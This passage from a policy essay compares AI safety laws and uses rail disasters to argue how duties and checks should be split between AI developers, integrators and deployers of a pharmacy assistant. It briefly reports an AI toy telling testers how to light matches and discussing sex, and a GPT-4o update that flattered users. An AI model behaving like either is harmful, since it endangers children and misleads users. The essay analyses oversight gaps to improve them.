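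These laws also focus on disasters. In California, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The pharmacy assistant's everyday mistakes would cause far less harm than that.

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, gave separate duties to developers and deployers of AI that helps make important decisions about people, including health care decisions. Developers had to use reasonable care and give deployers documentation. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact and notify consumers. A company that intentionally and substantially modified a system counted as a developer, so the law covered some integrators that the other states' laws leave out.

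Colorado's law was meant to prevent discrimination, so an assistant that sent the wrong tablets to customers of every kind would not clearly have broken it. The state postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and lawmakers worked on a replacement that year, so anyone relying on its duties would need to check the text now in force.

### South Korea's two kinds of AI business

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, distinguishes businesses that develop and supply AI from those that use that AI to offer products or services. The software firm probably belongs to the second group, and the pharmacy chain may too, since it offers the assistant to its customers.

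The Korean law distinguishes developers from deployers but gives most of its duties to both. Either kind of business must tell users in advance that a product relies on generative AI. If the AI is "high-impact", a category that includes some uses in health care, the business must also manage risks, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. Because these duties overlap, the developer and deployer of the same assistant could each assume that the other was supervising it.

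### The laws side by side

The last column places the three pharmacy companies, assuming that they do business in each jurisdiction.

| Law | Who has the duty | Main duties | From when | In the pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All developers of general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 | The developer |
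| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Notify the Commission, reduce risks, report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 | The developer, if its model is powerful enough |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025; weaker since July 2026 | The software firm and the chain |
| EU AI Act | Providers of systems that talk to people | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | The software firm |
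| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Manage risks, document, assess before launch, monitor | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) | Probably nobody, unless the assistant's purpose changes |
| EU AI Act | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor, keep logs | Same two dates | Probably nobody, for the same reason |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | January 2026 | The developer, if large enough |
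| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | 1 January 2027 | The developer, if large enough |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audit, among other duties | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | The developer, if large enough |
| Colorado SB 24-205, as passed in 2024 | Developers and deployers of AI for important decisions | Prevent discrimination, document, assess impact | 30 June 2026 after postponement; check the current text | Possibly all three |
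| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop AI or use it in their products | Notify users; manage risks and oversee high-impact AI | 22 January 2026 | The developer and the software firm, possibly the chain |

### Hazards that no law assigns

The largest gap concerns the integrator. Suppose the software firm fine-tunes the model on old customer chats and weakens its safeguards without noticing. In the EU, this fine-tuning uses far too little computing power to make the firm a model provider, and repeat prescriptions probably don't make the assistant high-risk. The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply only to large developers. The software firm has made the most dangerous change of the three companies, yet its only certain EU duties are to support its staff's AI literacy and to tell customers that they are talking to an AI.

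A duty to repeat the developer's safety tests after any fine-tuning would cover this case, whereas a lower compute threshold could still miss it.

Interface hazards can also fall outside the law even when every company complies with it. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor updates its system to be more accurate for elderly patients, within a plan declared in advance. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may work less well, though nobody has changed it. Taken separately, neither system has had a substantial modification. The cracking at Hatfield was also an interface hazard.

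A system's purpose can also change over time. An employer might license a general assistant for all its staff, and the personnel department might then use it to compare job candidates. Schnurr finds it unclear whether that makes the employer a provider of a high-risk system. An AI agent makes the question harder because it could start comparing candidates on its own, while the rule on changed purposes is written as if a company had decided to make the change.

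A high-risk system already on the market when the rules for it take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers new copies of the same design. The exemption spares companies from redoing finished work, but it gives integrators a reason to delay major safety improvements that would end it.

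If the hazard table for the pharmacy assistant had a column for the law that requires each precaution, most of that column would be blank. No law in the comparison clearly requires the software firm to build a separate check for chest pain, or the chain to have pharmacists read a sample of conversations. If the companies' own list of duties matches the legal list exactly, they have probably copied the law and made no one responsible for the hazards it doesn't cover.

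## Deciding who checks the deployer

A duty does little good unless someone outside the company checks compliance. Deployers are the hardest to check, because they are so numerous and most of the harm happens in their deployments. The checker could be the developer that supplies the model, a public regulator, or a body that both sides of the industry pay for. Britain's railway tried all three within ten years of the split.

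### The cascade

From 1994, each company that managed track or ran trains needed a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that its operation was safe enough to run. The regulator, the Railway Inspectorate, was by then part of the Health and Safety Executive. It approved Railtrack's safety case, and Railtrack approved those of the train operators, its own customers. This system became known as the cascade. According to the OECD report, the regulator also approved Railtrack's arrangements for judging the operators, so on paper it oversaw Railtrack's checks.

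The cascade had several attractions. Railtrack owned the signals, held the records of what had gone wrong at each one, and could judge how 25 new passenger companies would fit together on shared track. The system was also cheap for the state, since the Railway Inspectorate had 85 staff in March 1995 and only 88 three years later. And the government had at first expected Railtrack to stay in the public sector for some years, so the company approving the operators would not have been trying to profit from them.

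Instead, the government sold Railtrack in May 1996 and kept the cascade. The Safety and Standards Directorate, which approved safety cases, worked separately from Railtrack's commercial staff but was still part of Railtrack. It imposed legally binding standards on companies that paid Railtrack to use its track, an arrangement that had come to look improper by the late 1990s.

The OECD report cites a less familiar objection from a 2007 paper by Jack, that standards one company imposes on another can only be the legal minimum, whereas standards both agree on can come closer to the best level. A train operator might well spend more than the law required on a precaution it had helped to choose, but it had little reason to do so just because its supplier told it to.

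### Ladbroke Grove

On 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains commuter train left London's Paddington station, passed signal SN109 at red and ran almost head-on into a First Great Western express. The collision killed 31 people, including both drivers, and injured more than 400. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in two parts in 2001.

Drivers had passed SN109 at red eight times in the six years before the crash. Equipment for the overhead electric wires partly hid the signal as trains approached, and on the morning of the crash low sun was shining on its lamps. Cullen thought the Thames driver, Michael Hodder, had probably believed he had a signal to proceed.

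Hodder had qualified 13 days earlier. His training had not covered SN109's record, and the man who trained him on trains out of Paddington thought his job was to teach Hodder how to drive the train, not the route. Cullen found the company's training inadequate.

Railtrack knew the signal's record. In 1998 First Great Western's safety director wrote to ask what Railtrack meant to do about SN109, but no effective action followed. A committee should have examined how well drivers could see the signal, but none met. Cullen blamed poor management and the lack of anyone higher up checking whether such committees were meeting. According to Thompsons, a law firm that acts for trade unions, he called trains repeatedly passing one signal at red "effectively an unsafe condition" and regarded failing to solve the problem as accepting that condition.

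Railtrack had therefore approved the safety case of a company whose new drivers were learning nothing about one of Railtrack's worst signals. The best argument for the cascade was that Railtrack knew the track, but that knowledge did not reach the people training drivers through the approval process. Railtrack was also in an awkward position to press Thames Trains on how it prepared drivers for SN109, because Thames Trains could have asked why Railtrack had not moved the signal.

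Len Porter, who later ran the industry's safety board, recalled in the magazine RAIL that Cullen asked Railtrack's chief executive, Gerald Corbett, who was responsible for safety on the railway. After a long pause, Corbett replied, "Well, I suppose it's me."

The cascade alone does not explain the crash. Evans sees no specific link between the collision and privatisation, and notes that British Rail would have run the same types of train. The public regulator had also fallen short. Its former head accepted at the inquiry that it had lacked staff, had not pursued problems vigorously and had trusted the companies too much. Even if it had approved Thames Trains' safety case directly, it could have missed the gap in the company's training.

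### Direct approval and a shared standards body

The cascade ended before Cullen finished his report, when the Railway Inspectorate began approving the train operators' safety cases as well as Railtrack's at the end of 2000. In the second part of the report, Cullen supported direct approval by the regulator. He also wanted an industry body independent of Railtrack to set shared standards, and a separate body to investigate accidents. The government accepted all 74 of his recommendations at once, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*.

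Moving the standards out of Railtrack took longer. They went first to a subsidiary, Railway Safety, and then in April 2003 to the new Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), which is funded by its industry members. RSSB maintains national standards for both the track company and the train operators, monitors safety across the railway and manages research. It doesn't run trains or approve anyone's safety case. Evans found no close equivalent abroad, and suggested that Britain needed such a body because privatisation had created many powerful companies, none of them dominant.

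Cullen also advised keeping safety regulation separate from economic regulation because he thought their functions were "fundamentally different". The government combined them in 2006 anyway, mainly to simplify the structure. Supporters of combining them argue that somebody eventually has to weigh the cost of safety measures, and that one organisation may do this better than two.

Direct checking needed many more people, as the OECD report's staff figures show:

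| Date | Railway Inspectorate staff | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| December 1982 | 35 | British Rail runs everything |
| March 1994 | 71 | Eve of the split |
| March 1998 | 88 | Cascade in force |
| March 2000 | 108 | Months after Ladbroke Grove |
| March 2002 | 186 | Regulator approves operators directly |
| March 2006 | About 200 | Just before the merger with the economic regulator |

By 2006 a separate accident investigation branch employed another 45 people to do work that the original 35 had done alongside their other duties. The state's total had risen sevenfold. Public concern after the crashes would have raised the numbers anyway, but Evans thinks restructuring caused most of the increase, because there were more companies, more turnover among them and far more documents to read. He adds that the government may have been too slow to hire.

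The cascade had hidden part of this cost. The regulator's staff numbers hardly changed between 1995 and 1998, while Railtrack was approving the operators, but rose from 108 to 186 in the two years from March 2000, when the regulator took over that work. The case for direct approval rests on the conflict of interest, since nobody can show from accident figures that the change made trains safer. Evans says this is true of all such changes.

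### How AI developers police their customers

AI oversight also relies largely on a cascade, in which governments place duties on the largest developers and the developers decide who may build on their models. In Illinois, those duties will soon include independent audits. A developer publishes a usage policy, may ask questions before opening an account, and can suspend a customer that breaks the rules, though suspension works only while the developer hosts the model.

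The best-documented failure involves Kumma, a teddy bear that the Singapore-based toy maker FoloToy built on an OpenAI model. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that Kumma had told the group's testers how to find and light matches and had talked in depth about sex. OpenAI suspended FoloToy that week for violating its policies, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025).

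The suspension was quick but kept the toy from children only briefly. AFP reported that the bear was running on Coze, a platform owned by China's ByteDance. Unlike a train operator, a deployer can switch to a rival supplier, so a ban by one developer does not protect the public from the product.

Four months later, FoloToy was still advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, although OpenAI told PIRG that the ban remained in force. Landymore writes in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that the company might have been making a false claim, have opened an account under another name, or have been using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI did not clear this up.

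PIRG also tried signing up as a customer in March 2026. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked it "no substantive vetting questions" and required little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the product was for and whether it was meant for minors. The group then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on each of three platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time. One of the three was Anthropic's, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, so Anthropic's questions did not stop the group from building the chatbot there. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys on sale online whose makers claimed to use them.

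OpenAI replied that it requires every developer to protect minors, acts against those that don't, and runs classifiers (programs that flag suspect text) on the traffic. A public inspector would struggle to match the speed of this checking. But in Kumma's case the suspension followed a report by outsiders who had bought the toy and talked to it.

A developer may not know that a product uses its model. In December 2025, PIRG criticised a toy from another company, Alilo. OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no traffic from its domain, according to the Ars Technica article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI was investigating whether Alilo was reaching its models some other way. Similarly, the developer may never have heard of the pharmacy chain, whose contract is with the software firm.

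The AI cascade is therefore looser than the railway's. A train operator had to persuade Railtrack with evidence that it could run trains safely before it ran any, and the regulator had approved how Railtrack judged that evidence. An AI deployer typically starts without first presenting such evidence and faces questions only if something goes wrong. No public body has to approve how the developer vets its customers.

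### Customers who pay the checker or compete with it

A developer loses revenue when it refuses or suspends a customer, but it also has a reputation to protect. OpenAI's treatment of FoloToy shows that bad publicity can make a developer act within days. But suspending a small toy maker costs a large developer almost nothing, so the case is weak evidence of what it would do if its biggest customer broke the same rule. Concern for reputation also prompts action only when people notice the harm. Hardly anyone will trace a customer's illness to a tablet of the wrong strength, whereas reporters can film a teddy bear talking about matches.

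Competition is a reason not to have the developer check the deployer. If the developer launched its own pharmacy assistant, it could hold up the software firm's approval, demand to see the firm's test results and standing instructions in the name of safety, or suspend the firm for a fault that the developer's own product shares. A suspension would look suspicious even if the developer made it in good faith.

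OpenAI's work with toy companies is an example of mixed interests. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with Mattel, one of the world's largest toy companies, to make AI products based on Mattel's brands. By December 2025, Mattel had become less keen on the idea, The National (2025) reported. In a letter citing PIRG's findings about Kumma, a California state senator asked both companies to explain their plans for child safety (California State Senate, 2026). The Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), in a letter urging the Federal Trade Commission to act on AI toys, questioned why OpenAI would enter such a partnership when it says ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13.

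Kumma's faults were real, so suspending FoloToy is not evidence of bias. But a developer with a partner in the toy business should not be the only body deciding which other toy makers are safe. Railtrack's position after 1996 had the same problem, whether or not its staff ever favoured anyone.

### Utah's check on prescribing

Utah has tried putting a public body in charge. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can sign an agreement that relaxes a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time, if the agency responsible for the rule also signs. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a pilot under such an agreement. Its app issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit.

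*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes an app that photographs the patient's face, takes a medical history and scores the severity of the acne. It can prescribe only a short list of creams and gels. It must either block minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne or pass them to a doctor.

Supervision loosens in stages. Doctors approve each of the first 100 prescriptions before it goes out. Up to the 500th, the AI issues the prescription and doctors review it afterwards. From then on they review a sample. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds the conditions:

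- Two independent Utah doctors must approve every prescription in the first stage.
- The company can apply to move on only if the doctors agree with the AI in at least 95% of cases and it has missed no "hard stop", a rule that should have blocked the patient.
- In the last stage doctors check at least 10% of cases every month, though some press reports describe the sample as weekly.
- After a severe adverse event or critical failure, doctors go back to reviewing everything.

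The state can end the arrangement at any time. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also states that it is not an endorsement of Nolla's technology and bars the company from implying otherwise in its advertising.

This is far stronger than an email address and a credit card, because the company has to earn each reduction in supervision with results. The numbers are small, though. Suppose that one prescription in 100 is seriously wrong. The chance that 100 reviewed cases contain no such error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A useful approximation is that after n cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n (at 95% confidence):

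- 100 clean cases leave room for an error rate of up to 3%.
- 500 clean cases leave room for up to 0.6%.

An error rate of 0.6% may be tolerable for acne cream, since most mistakes with it do little lasting harm. If the pharmacy assistant placed 4,000 orders a day, the same rate would mean 24 wrong orders, some of them for heart tablets. Hard stops are even more difficult to test. If two applicants in 100 are pregnant, the first stage tests the pregnancy rule only twice.

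Utah's earlier pilot with a company called Doctronic, which renews existing prescriptions, could at first move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions of any kind. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250, so that easy cases in one group don't lead to lighter supervision of difficult cases in another. In a third pilot, Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric medicines and must reach more than 98% agreement over 250 cases, then 99% over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

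A public checker can also have mixed motives. Utah's AI office has to both protect the public and foster innovation. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter urging it to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused the next day. It argued in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and said it had no financial interest in any company. The state was right that this stage was the safest time to continue, but the board also objected to what would follow.

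The same letter promised to involve the board more in vetting, and the board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office. New proposals must also go through outside evaluators. TechRepublic reports that an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* in March had found meaningful safeguards in the Doctronic pilot but called for independent evaluation and public reporting of its performance.

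Utah's method depends on an existing licensing requirement, which most AI products don't face. Prescribing already requires a licence, so Nolla needed the state's permission, and the state could attach conditions to it. A toy maker faces no such requirement, and the pharmacy assistant might not need permission in some places either, because it only renews what a doctor has prescribed.

### Choosing the checker

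The checker should be able to refuse approval without losing money, and should gain nothing from a competitor's failure. It also needs to understand the work, see the finished product in use, and have the power to stop it. No single candidate meets all these conditions.

| Checker | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Spots misuse in its traffic and cuts off access at once | Earns money from the customer, or competes with it |
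| Public regulator | Can stop the product whichever model it runs on | Needs many expert staff, and a law that gives it the power |
| Paid auditor | Brings specialists to a detailed test | Depends on the company for its fee |
| Shared industry body | Writes tests that both sides accept | Cannot easily discipline its own members |

It makes sense to split the checking between the developer and a public body. The developer should keep policing its own service, because nobody else can cut off a dangerous customer in minutes. But if a product could seriously injure people, a public body, not the developer, should decide whether the evidence shows it is safe enough to launch, and that decision should apply whichever model the deployer uses. A developer that competes with the deployer should also have to give its reasons for suspending it to somebody independent, who can reverse the suspension.

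Shared tests belong with a body like RSSB, with integrators and deployers as members alongside developers. Giving the tests to the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, would be closer to leaving the standards with Railtrack.

For the pharmacy assistant, the health regulator could require pharmacists to approve every order at first, then relax that requirement separately for each group of medicines. A new version of the model should return the assistant to the first stage, because the earlier results came from a different product. The pharmacists who review orders should not receive a bonus that depends on how soon the reviews end. Nolla also has a financial reason to end its doctors' reviews early. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) lists its starting price as $4.99 a month, which can hardly pay for two doctors to examine each case.

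### Finding the staff

At 4,000 orders a day, reviewing one in ten means reading 400 conversations. If each takes three minutes, that is 20 hours of work a day, or roughly three full-time pharmacists. Reviewing every order, as the first stage requires, would take about 30 pharmacists, so the chain would have to start with a few shops.

A regulator faces a larger version of the same problem. If one inspector could examine 40 deployers properly in a year, an annual check on the 18,000 organisations that used Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in 2023 would take 450 inspectors, more than twice the Railway Inspectorate's staff in 2006. If only one in 50 of those organisations had a product that could seriously injure someone, nine inspectors could check them all each year. A regulator could therefore staff a public check only if it chose deployers by how much harm their products could do and left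 the rest to developers and ordinary consumer law.

The inspectors also have to be in place before the products reach the market. When Britain split its railway, the inspectorate had 71 people, and it grew to 186 over the next eight years, after two fatal crashes had exposed the shortage.

### Signs of a paper check

A paper check approves companies without finding out anything about them. One sign of this is that the answers have no effect. One way to test for it is to answer yes when a sign-up form asks whether a product is for children, and see whether anyone follows up. Another sign is that a checker has approved hundreds of companies and never refused or delayed one. This suggests that it isn't examining applicants, though it may have had unusually good ones.

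Another problem is that the checker reads about the work but never watches it. A safety case can describe a complete training course for drivers while the trainer in the cab believes somebody else is teaching the signals. An inspector of the pharmacy chain should ask a pharmacist on duty what happens when a customer mentions chest pain, then type such a message into the assistant to check the answer.

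When pharmacists agree with an AI on nearly every medication order, the AI may be good, or the pharmacists may be tired and approving whatever appears on the screen. Checkers can find out which by inserting some orders they know to be wrong. If the pharmacists stop only 12 of 20 such orders, their review catches about 60% of errors of that kind, even if the agreement rate is very high.

Repeated warnings with no change are the most serious sign, because they mean the check is finding problems and nobody is acting on them. Eight trains had passed signal SN109 at red, and somebody recorded it each time. A checker should decide in advance how many similar failures will require stopping the product, and name the person who must stop it.

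## Writing the agreement between developer and deployer

Anyone who checks a deployer needs to know what each company agreed to do. On a railway, this may be recorded in an interface agreement, in which two companies list the hazards they share and say who controls each one. Countries differ on whether companies must have one. Derailments in the United States and Spain suggest that the harder part is keeping the plan for controlling these hazards accurate after somebody changes it.

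### What railway law requires in writing

In Britain, regulation 22 of *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* (ROGS) requires companies whose track or trains affect each other to cooperate "as far as is necessary" for each to meet its safety duties. Contractors who work on a railway company's premises or equipment have the same duty. The regulation does not mention a written agreement.

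If companies can't agree, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) expects them to try every way of settling the matter themselves, according to its *Duty of cooperation/dispute resolution*. Senior managers meet, and the companies exchange "reasonable request" letters. ORR steps in only after the industry's own procedures have failed. An open-ended duty covers hazards that nobody thought to list, but under the regulation, an inspector has no shared document to read until the companies are in dispute.

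Australian law goes further. Companies that run track or trains must seek interface agreements with each other, as the national rail safety regulator explains in ONRSR's *Guideline Using the Template Interface Agreement for Rail or Road Crossings*. A template for track managers and train operators, ACCC's *Template Rollingstock operations Above rail Interface Agreement*, gives an idea of the contents:

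- the measures that control the shared risks
- each company's role in those measures
- how the companies will exchange information and monitor compliance
- how they will review and revise the agreement

A company that fails to assess the risks or seek an agreement faces a penalty of up to A$500,000. If the other side refuses or stalls, the company can take the matter to the regulator, according to ONRSR's *Interface Agreements Fact Sheet*. The regulator can then decide the arrangements. The *Safety Interface Agreement Template* (2019) from OTHR, a small heritage railway, notes that each company must keep a register of its agreements and of any arrangements the regulator has imposed.

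The EU's method starts with a change rather than a relationship. According to ERA, the EU's rail agency, the change can be technical, operational or organisational. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* requires whoever proposes a change that affects safety to judge whether it is significant. The criteria are how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, whether anyone can monitor and undo it, and whether several recent small changes add up to a large one.

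A significant change needs a full risk assessment, which an independent body checks. The proposer keeps a hazard record that lists each hazard, the safety measures and the organisation responsible for them. If one company cannot control a hazard alone, it must pass the hazard to a company that can. The first company may mark the hazard as controlled only after the other company has assessed the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution.

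That last rule is the most useful of these for AI because it stops a company from marking a hazard as closed on the assumption that somebody else has dealt with it. The method's weak point is that the proposer decides whether its own change is significant.

A newer Australian rule, which took full effect on 28 February 2026, has a similar weakness. ONRSR requires operators on the main national network to consider how a change would affect the railway's ability to work as one system, and to write a management plan if there would be an effect. But if other companies object, the operator making the change still decides what to do, according to ONRSR's *Consultation Feedback Report Interoperability of railway operations*. Similarly, an AI developer replacing a model version still decides what to do if its customers object.

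### The curve at DuPont

On 18 December 2017, the first train to carry paying passengers on a rebuilt line in Washington State entered a 30 mph curve near DuPont at 78 mph. It derailed from a bridge, and several carriages fell onto a motorway. Three passengers died and 65 people were injured, according to the federal accident investigators' report, *Amtrak Passenger Train 501 Derailment* (NTSB, 2019).

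Several organisations shared the project. The state transport department managed the funding and hired Amtrak, the national passenger operator, to run the trains. Sound Transit, a regional transit authority, owned the track and oversaw its reconstruction. BNSF, a freight railway, directed the traffic and prepared the timetable.

Sound Transit had found the hazard more than two years earlier. In April 2015 it rated the risk of trains derailing by taking curves too fast as "unacceptable" in its hazard log. The main planned remedy was positive train control, which brakes a speeding train automatically. With the planned measures in place, the rating improved to "undesirable", which senior managers could accept by signing for it.

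Then the installation fell behind schedule, and nobody updated the log. On the day of the crash, the hazard was marked "Completed Accepted", but the equipment was not working. The trains relied on procedures and a speed limit printed in the timetable, although Sound Transit's safety plan ranked procedures and training as the weakest kind of protection.

A "crew focus zone", in which the conductor has to warn the driver of an approaching speed limit, would have been a cheap substitute. Sound Transit had set one up on the part of the line that its own trains used, but not at the DuPont curve, where only Amtrak would run passenger trains. Its managers told investigators that setting one up there was up to Amtrak.

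Two Amtrak supervisors had noticed that the curve needed extra protection but did not tell senior managers. Amtrak planned to add a focus zone in January, several weeks after the line opened. The transport department had required Sound Transit to certify that the line was "safe and ready for use", but had no formal way to oversee the certification.

At a public hearing, a member of the investigating board asked managers from these organisations who had been responsible for dealing with the curve. Nobody answered, and he said that was what he had been afraid of.

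The organisations had separate contracts for construction and maintenance, the quality of the service, and Amtrak's use of the track. Yet the NTSB found no requirement for Sound Transit, Amtrak or the transport department to give the curve additional protection. The Amtrak team that handled agreements with track owners said it rarely discussed safety with them.

A better agreement would not have removed every cause. The driver had made only one round trip on the new line and did not recognise an alarm on the new locomotive. But he knew about the curve and meant to slow down, so a reminder from the conductor might well have been enough.

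### The disconnected brake system at Santiago

On 24 July 2013, a high-speed train approached the Spanish city of Santiago de Compostela while its driver was on a work call. It entered a curve with an 80 km/h limit at about 200 km/h. The derailment killed 80 people, or 79 by the count in the criminal case.

The train carried ERTMS, a European control system that supervises speed continuously and brakes automatically. But as a speaker told an inquiry by Spain's Congress of Deputies, the train was running on ASFA, an older system that checks speed only near signals.

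The train operator, Renfe, had asked to disconnect ERTMS on these trains in June 2012 because faults were causing delays, and Adif, the infrastructure manager, agreed. According to Bustos (2026), in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?*, the permission was at first for one month, but the system stayed off until the crash more than a year later. Nobody assessed how the disconnection would affect safety at that curve. Engineers from Ineco, a public engineering company, had already advised against running the trains without ERTMS.

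In July 2024, a judge sentenced the driver, Francisco Garzón, and Adif's former head of operating safety, Andrés Cortabitarte, to 30 months in prison each (Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* (2024)). In January 2026, an appeal court upheld the driver's sentence but acquitted Cortabitarte, ruling that he had followed the established standards for opening new lines, according to Ara's *The former head of traffic safety at Adif has been acquitted*.

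Bustos reports that two of the three judges found no Spanish or EU law that required a further risk study at the time, and no proof that such a study would have prevented the crash. The third judge disagreed, arguing that European technical standards did require a risk assessment before the line opened.

Victims and the driver have since appealed to Spain's Constitutional Court, according to Reinero's *Víctimas de Angrois recurren al Constitucional la absolución del cargo de Adif* (2026). News came on 15 October 2026 that a judge had suspended Garzón's prison term while the government considers his pardon request. He remains the only person convicted (El Español's *La jueza suspende la entrada a prisión del maquinista de Angrois* (2026)).

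The acquittal does not mean that the disconnection was safe, because the court was deciding whether one man had committed a crime, and the lack of a clear duty counted in his favour. If Adif and Renfe had agreed in writing that the permission would lapse every month unless they assessed the risk together, they would have had about a dozen occasions to consider the danger at the curve.

### What AI law requires a developer to hand over

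Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their products. The documentation must help those companies understand what the model can and cannot do. An annex sets the minimum contents, including:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of product it suits
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
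- the release date, the model's size and general design, and the form and maximum length of its inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions needed to build it into a product
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it

The list does not include safety test results or a notice period for changes, though the developer must keep the documentation up to date. Developers that have signed the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to answer requests for the information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. In the pharmacy case, only the software firm can ask for these documents. The chain is not building a product, so it has to get them through its contract with the software firm.

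Article 25(4) comes closer to Australia's compulsory agreements. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This requirement will start to matter when the first high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. The pharmacy assistant is probably not high-risk, so the firm and its suppliers can leave these matters out of their contract.

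### Version changes under standard terms

For most products, the developer's standard terms and published policies take the place of a negotiated agreement. They tend to give deployers more useful commitments about when a model will be retired than about how it will behave. Anthropic's policy in 2025, for example, committed it to at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In their standard terms, developers generally disclaim any warranty that a model will suit a customer's purpose, and they rarely promise to test it for that purpose.

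Developers often let deployers choose between a dated version of a model, which is meant to stay the same, and a general model name that automatically switches to newer versions. A deployer that picks the general name has agreed to changes it may not hear about.

Such changes can break a product even when the model is no less capable. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave 50 programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of answers that would run as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. A person would have ignored the marks, but software that ran the answers unedited would have failed.

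The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, was more worrying because OpenAI had tested it. OpenAI later said that its automated tests and small user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The pharmacy assistant has 60,000 conversations in that time. Products fixed to an older dated version did not receive the update.

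Another gap is how long logs are kept. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept text sent through its API for up to 30 days to detect abuse. If a customer falls ill two months after a wrong order, the developer may no longer have the logs to examine.

### A draft for the pharmacy assistant

The pharmacy example needs two contracts, one between the chain and the software firm and one between the software firm and the developer. The draft clauses below are for the first contract. The software firm should not promise the chain anything that depends on the developer unless the developer has promised the firm the same thing. The time periods are illustrative, and indemnities would go in a separate part of the contract.

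The agreement should begin with intended use and its limits:

> The assistant renews routine prescriptions for adults who already have one on the chain's records. It does not assess symptoms, change doses or order sedatives. It does not place orders for anyone who has left hospital in the past 90 days.

Each limit also needs a working control, or it will be no more effective than the speed limit in the DuPont timetable. The software firm can block sedatives in the ordering tool. Both companies may be unaware that a customer has just left hospital, so the assistant has to ask. If the customer doesn't answer, the order should go to a pharmacist.

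Next come the shared hazards and their owners. The companies can attach their hazard table, with a named person for each control, and add a rule about when a hazard counts as closed:

> A hazard stays open until its owner has accepted it in writing and both companies have seen the control pass a test. If the owner delays or switches off the control, the hazard reopens that day. The assistant then places no orders affected by the hazard until both companies have agreed on a temporary control.

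Someone should search the table every month for words such as "future" and "planned". The DuPont log listed "Future positive train control" as a remedy, and an entry like that should never be marked "completed".

The clause on changes has to bind both companies, because either can make the assistant more dangerous:

> The software firm gives the chain 60 days' notice of a new model version and 14 days' notice of changes to the standing instructions or tools. The chain gives the software firm 30 days' notice before offering the assistant to a new group of patients. Neither company puts a change into use until both have approved the test results. Permission to switch off a safeguard ends after 7 days unless both companies renew it in writing.

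The last sentence covers the situation that arose in Spain. If the separate check for symptoms raises so many false alarms that customers complain, the software firm might turn it off for a few days. Without an end date, the check could easily stay off for a year.

Sixty days may seem long for a new model version, but the work fills most of it:

| Days after notice | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
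| 0 | Software firm | Tells the chain what is changing and starts a test copy of the assistant |
| 1–20 | Software firm | Repeats every safety test on the test copy |
| 21–35 | Software firm | Corrects the instructions and tools, then tests again |
| 36–50 | Chain | Has pharmacists try realistic messages, then approves or refuses the change |
| 51–60 | Both | Start with a few shops, and keep the old version ready |

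To keep to this timetable, the software firm needs the developer to provide the new version at least 60 days before it withdraws the old one. Moving to a rival's model would take perhaps 180 days: 60 to rebuild the assistant, 60 to test it, and 60 in which pharmacists approve every order before supervision loosens. Sixty days' notice of retirement would cover only a third of that, so the firm should keep a second model partly tested.

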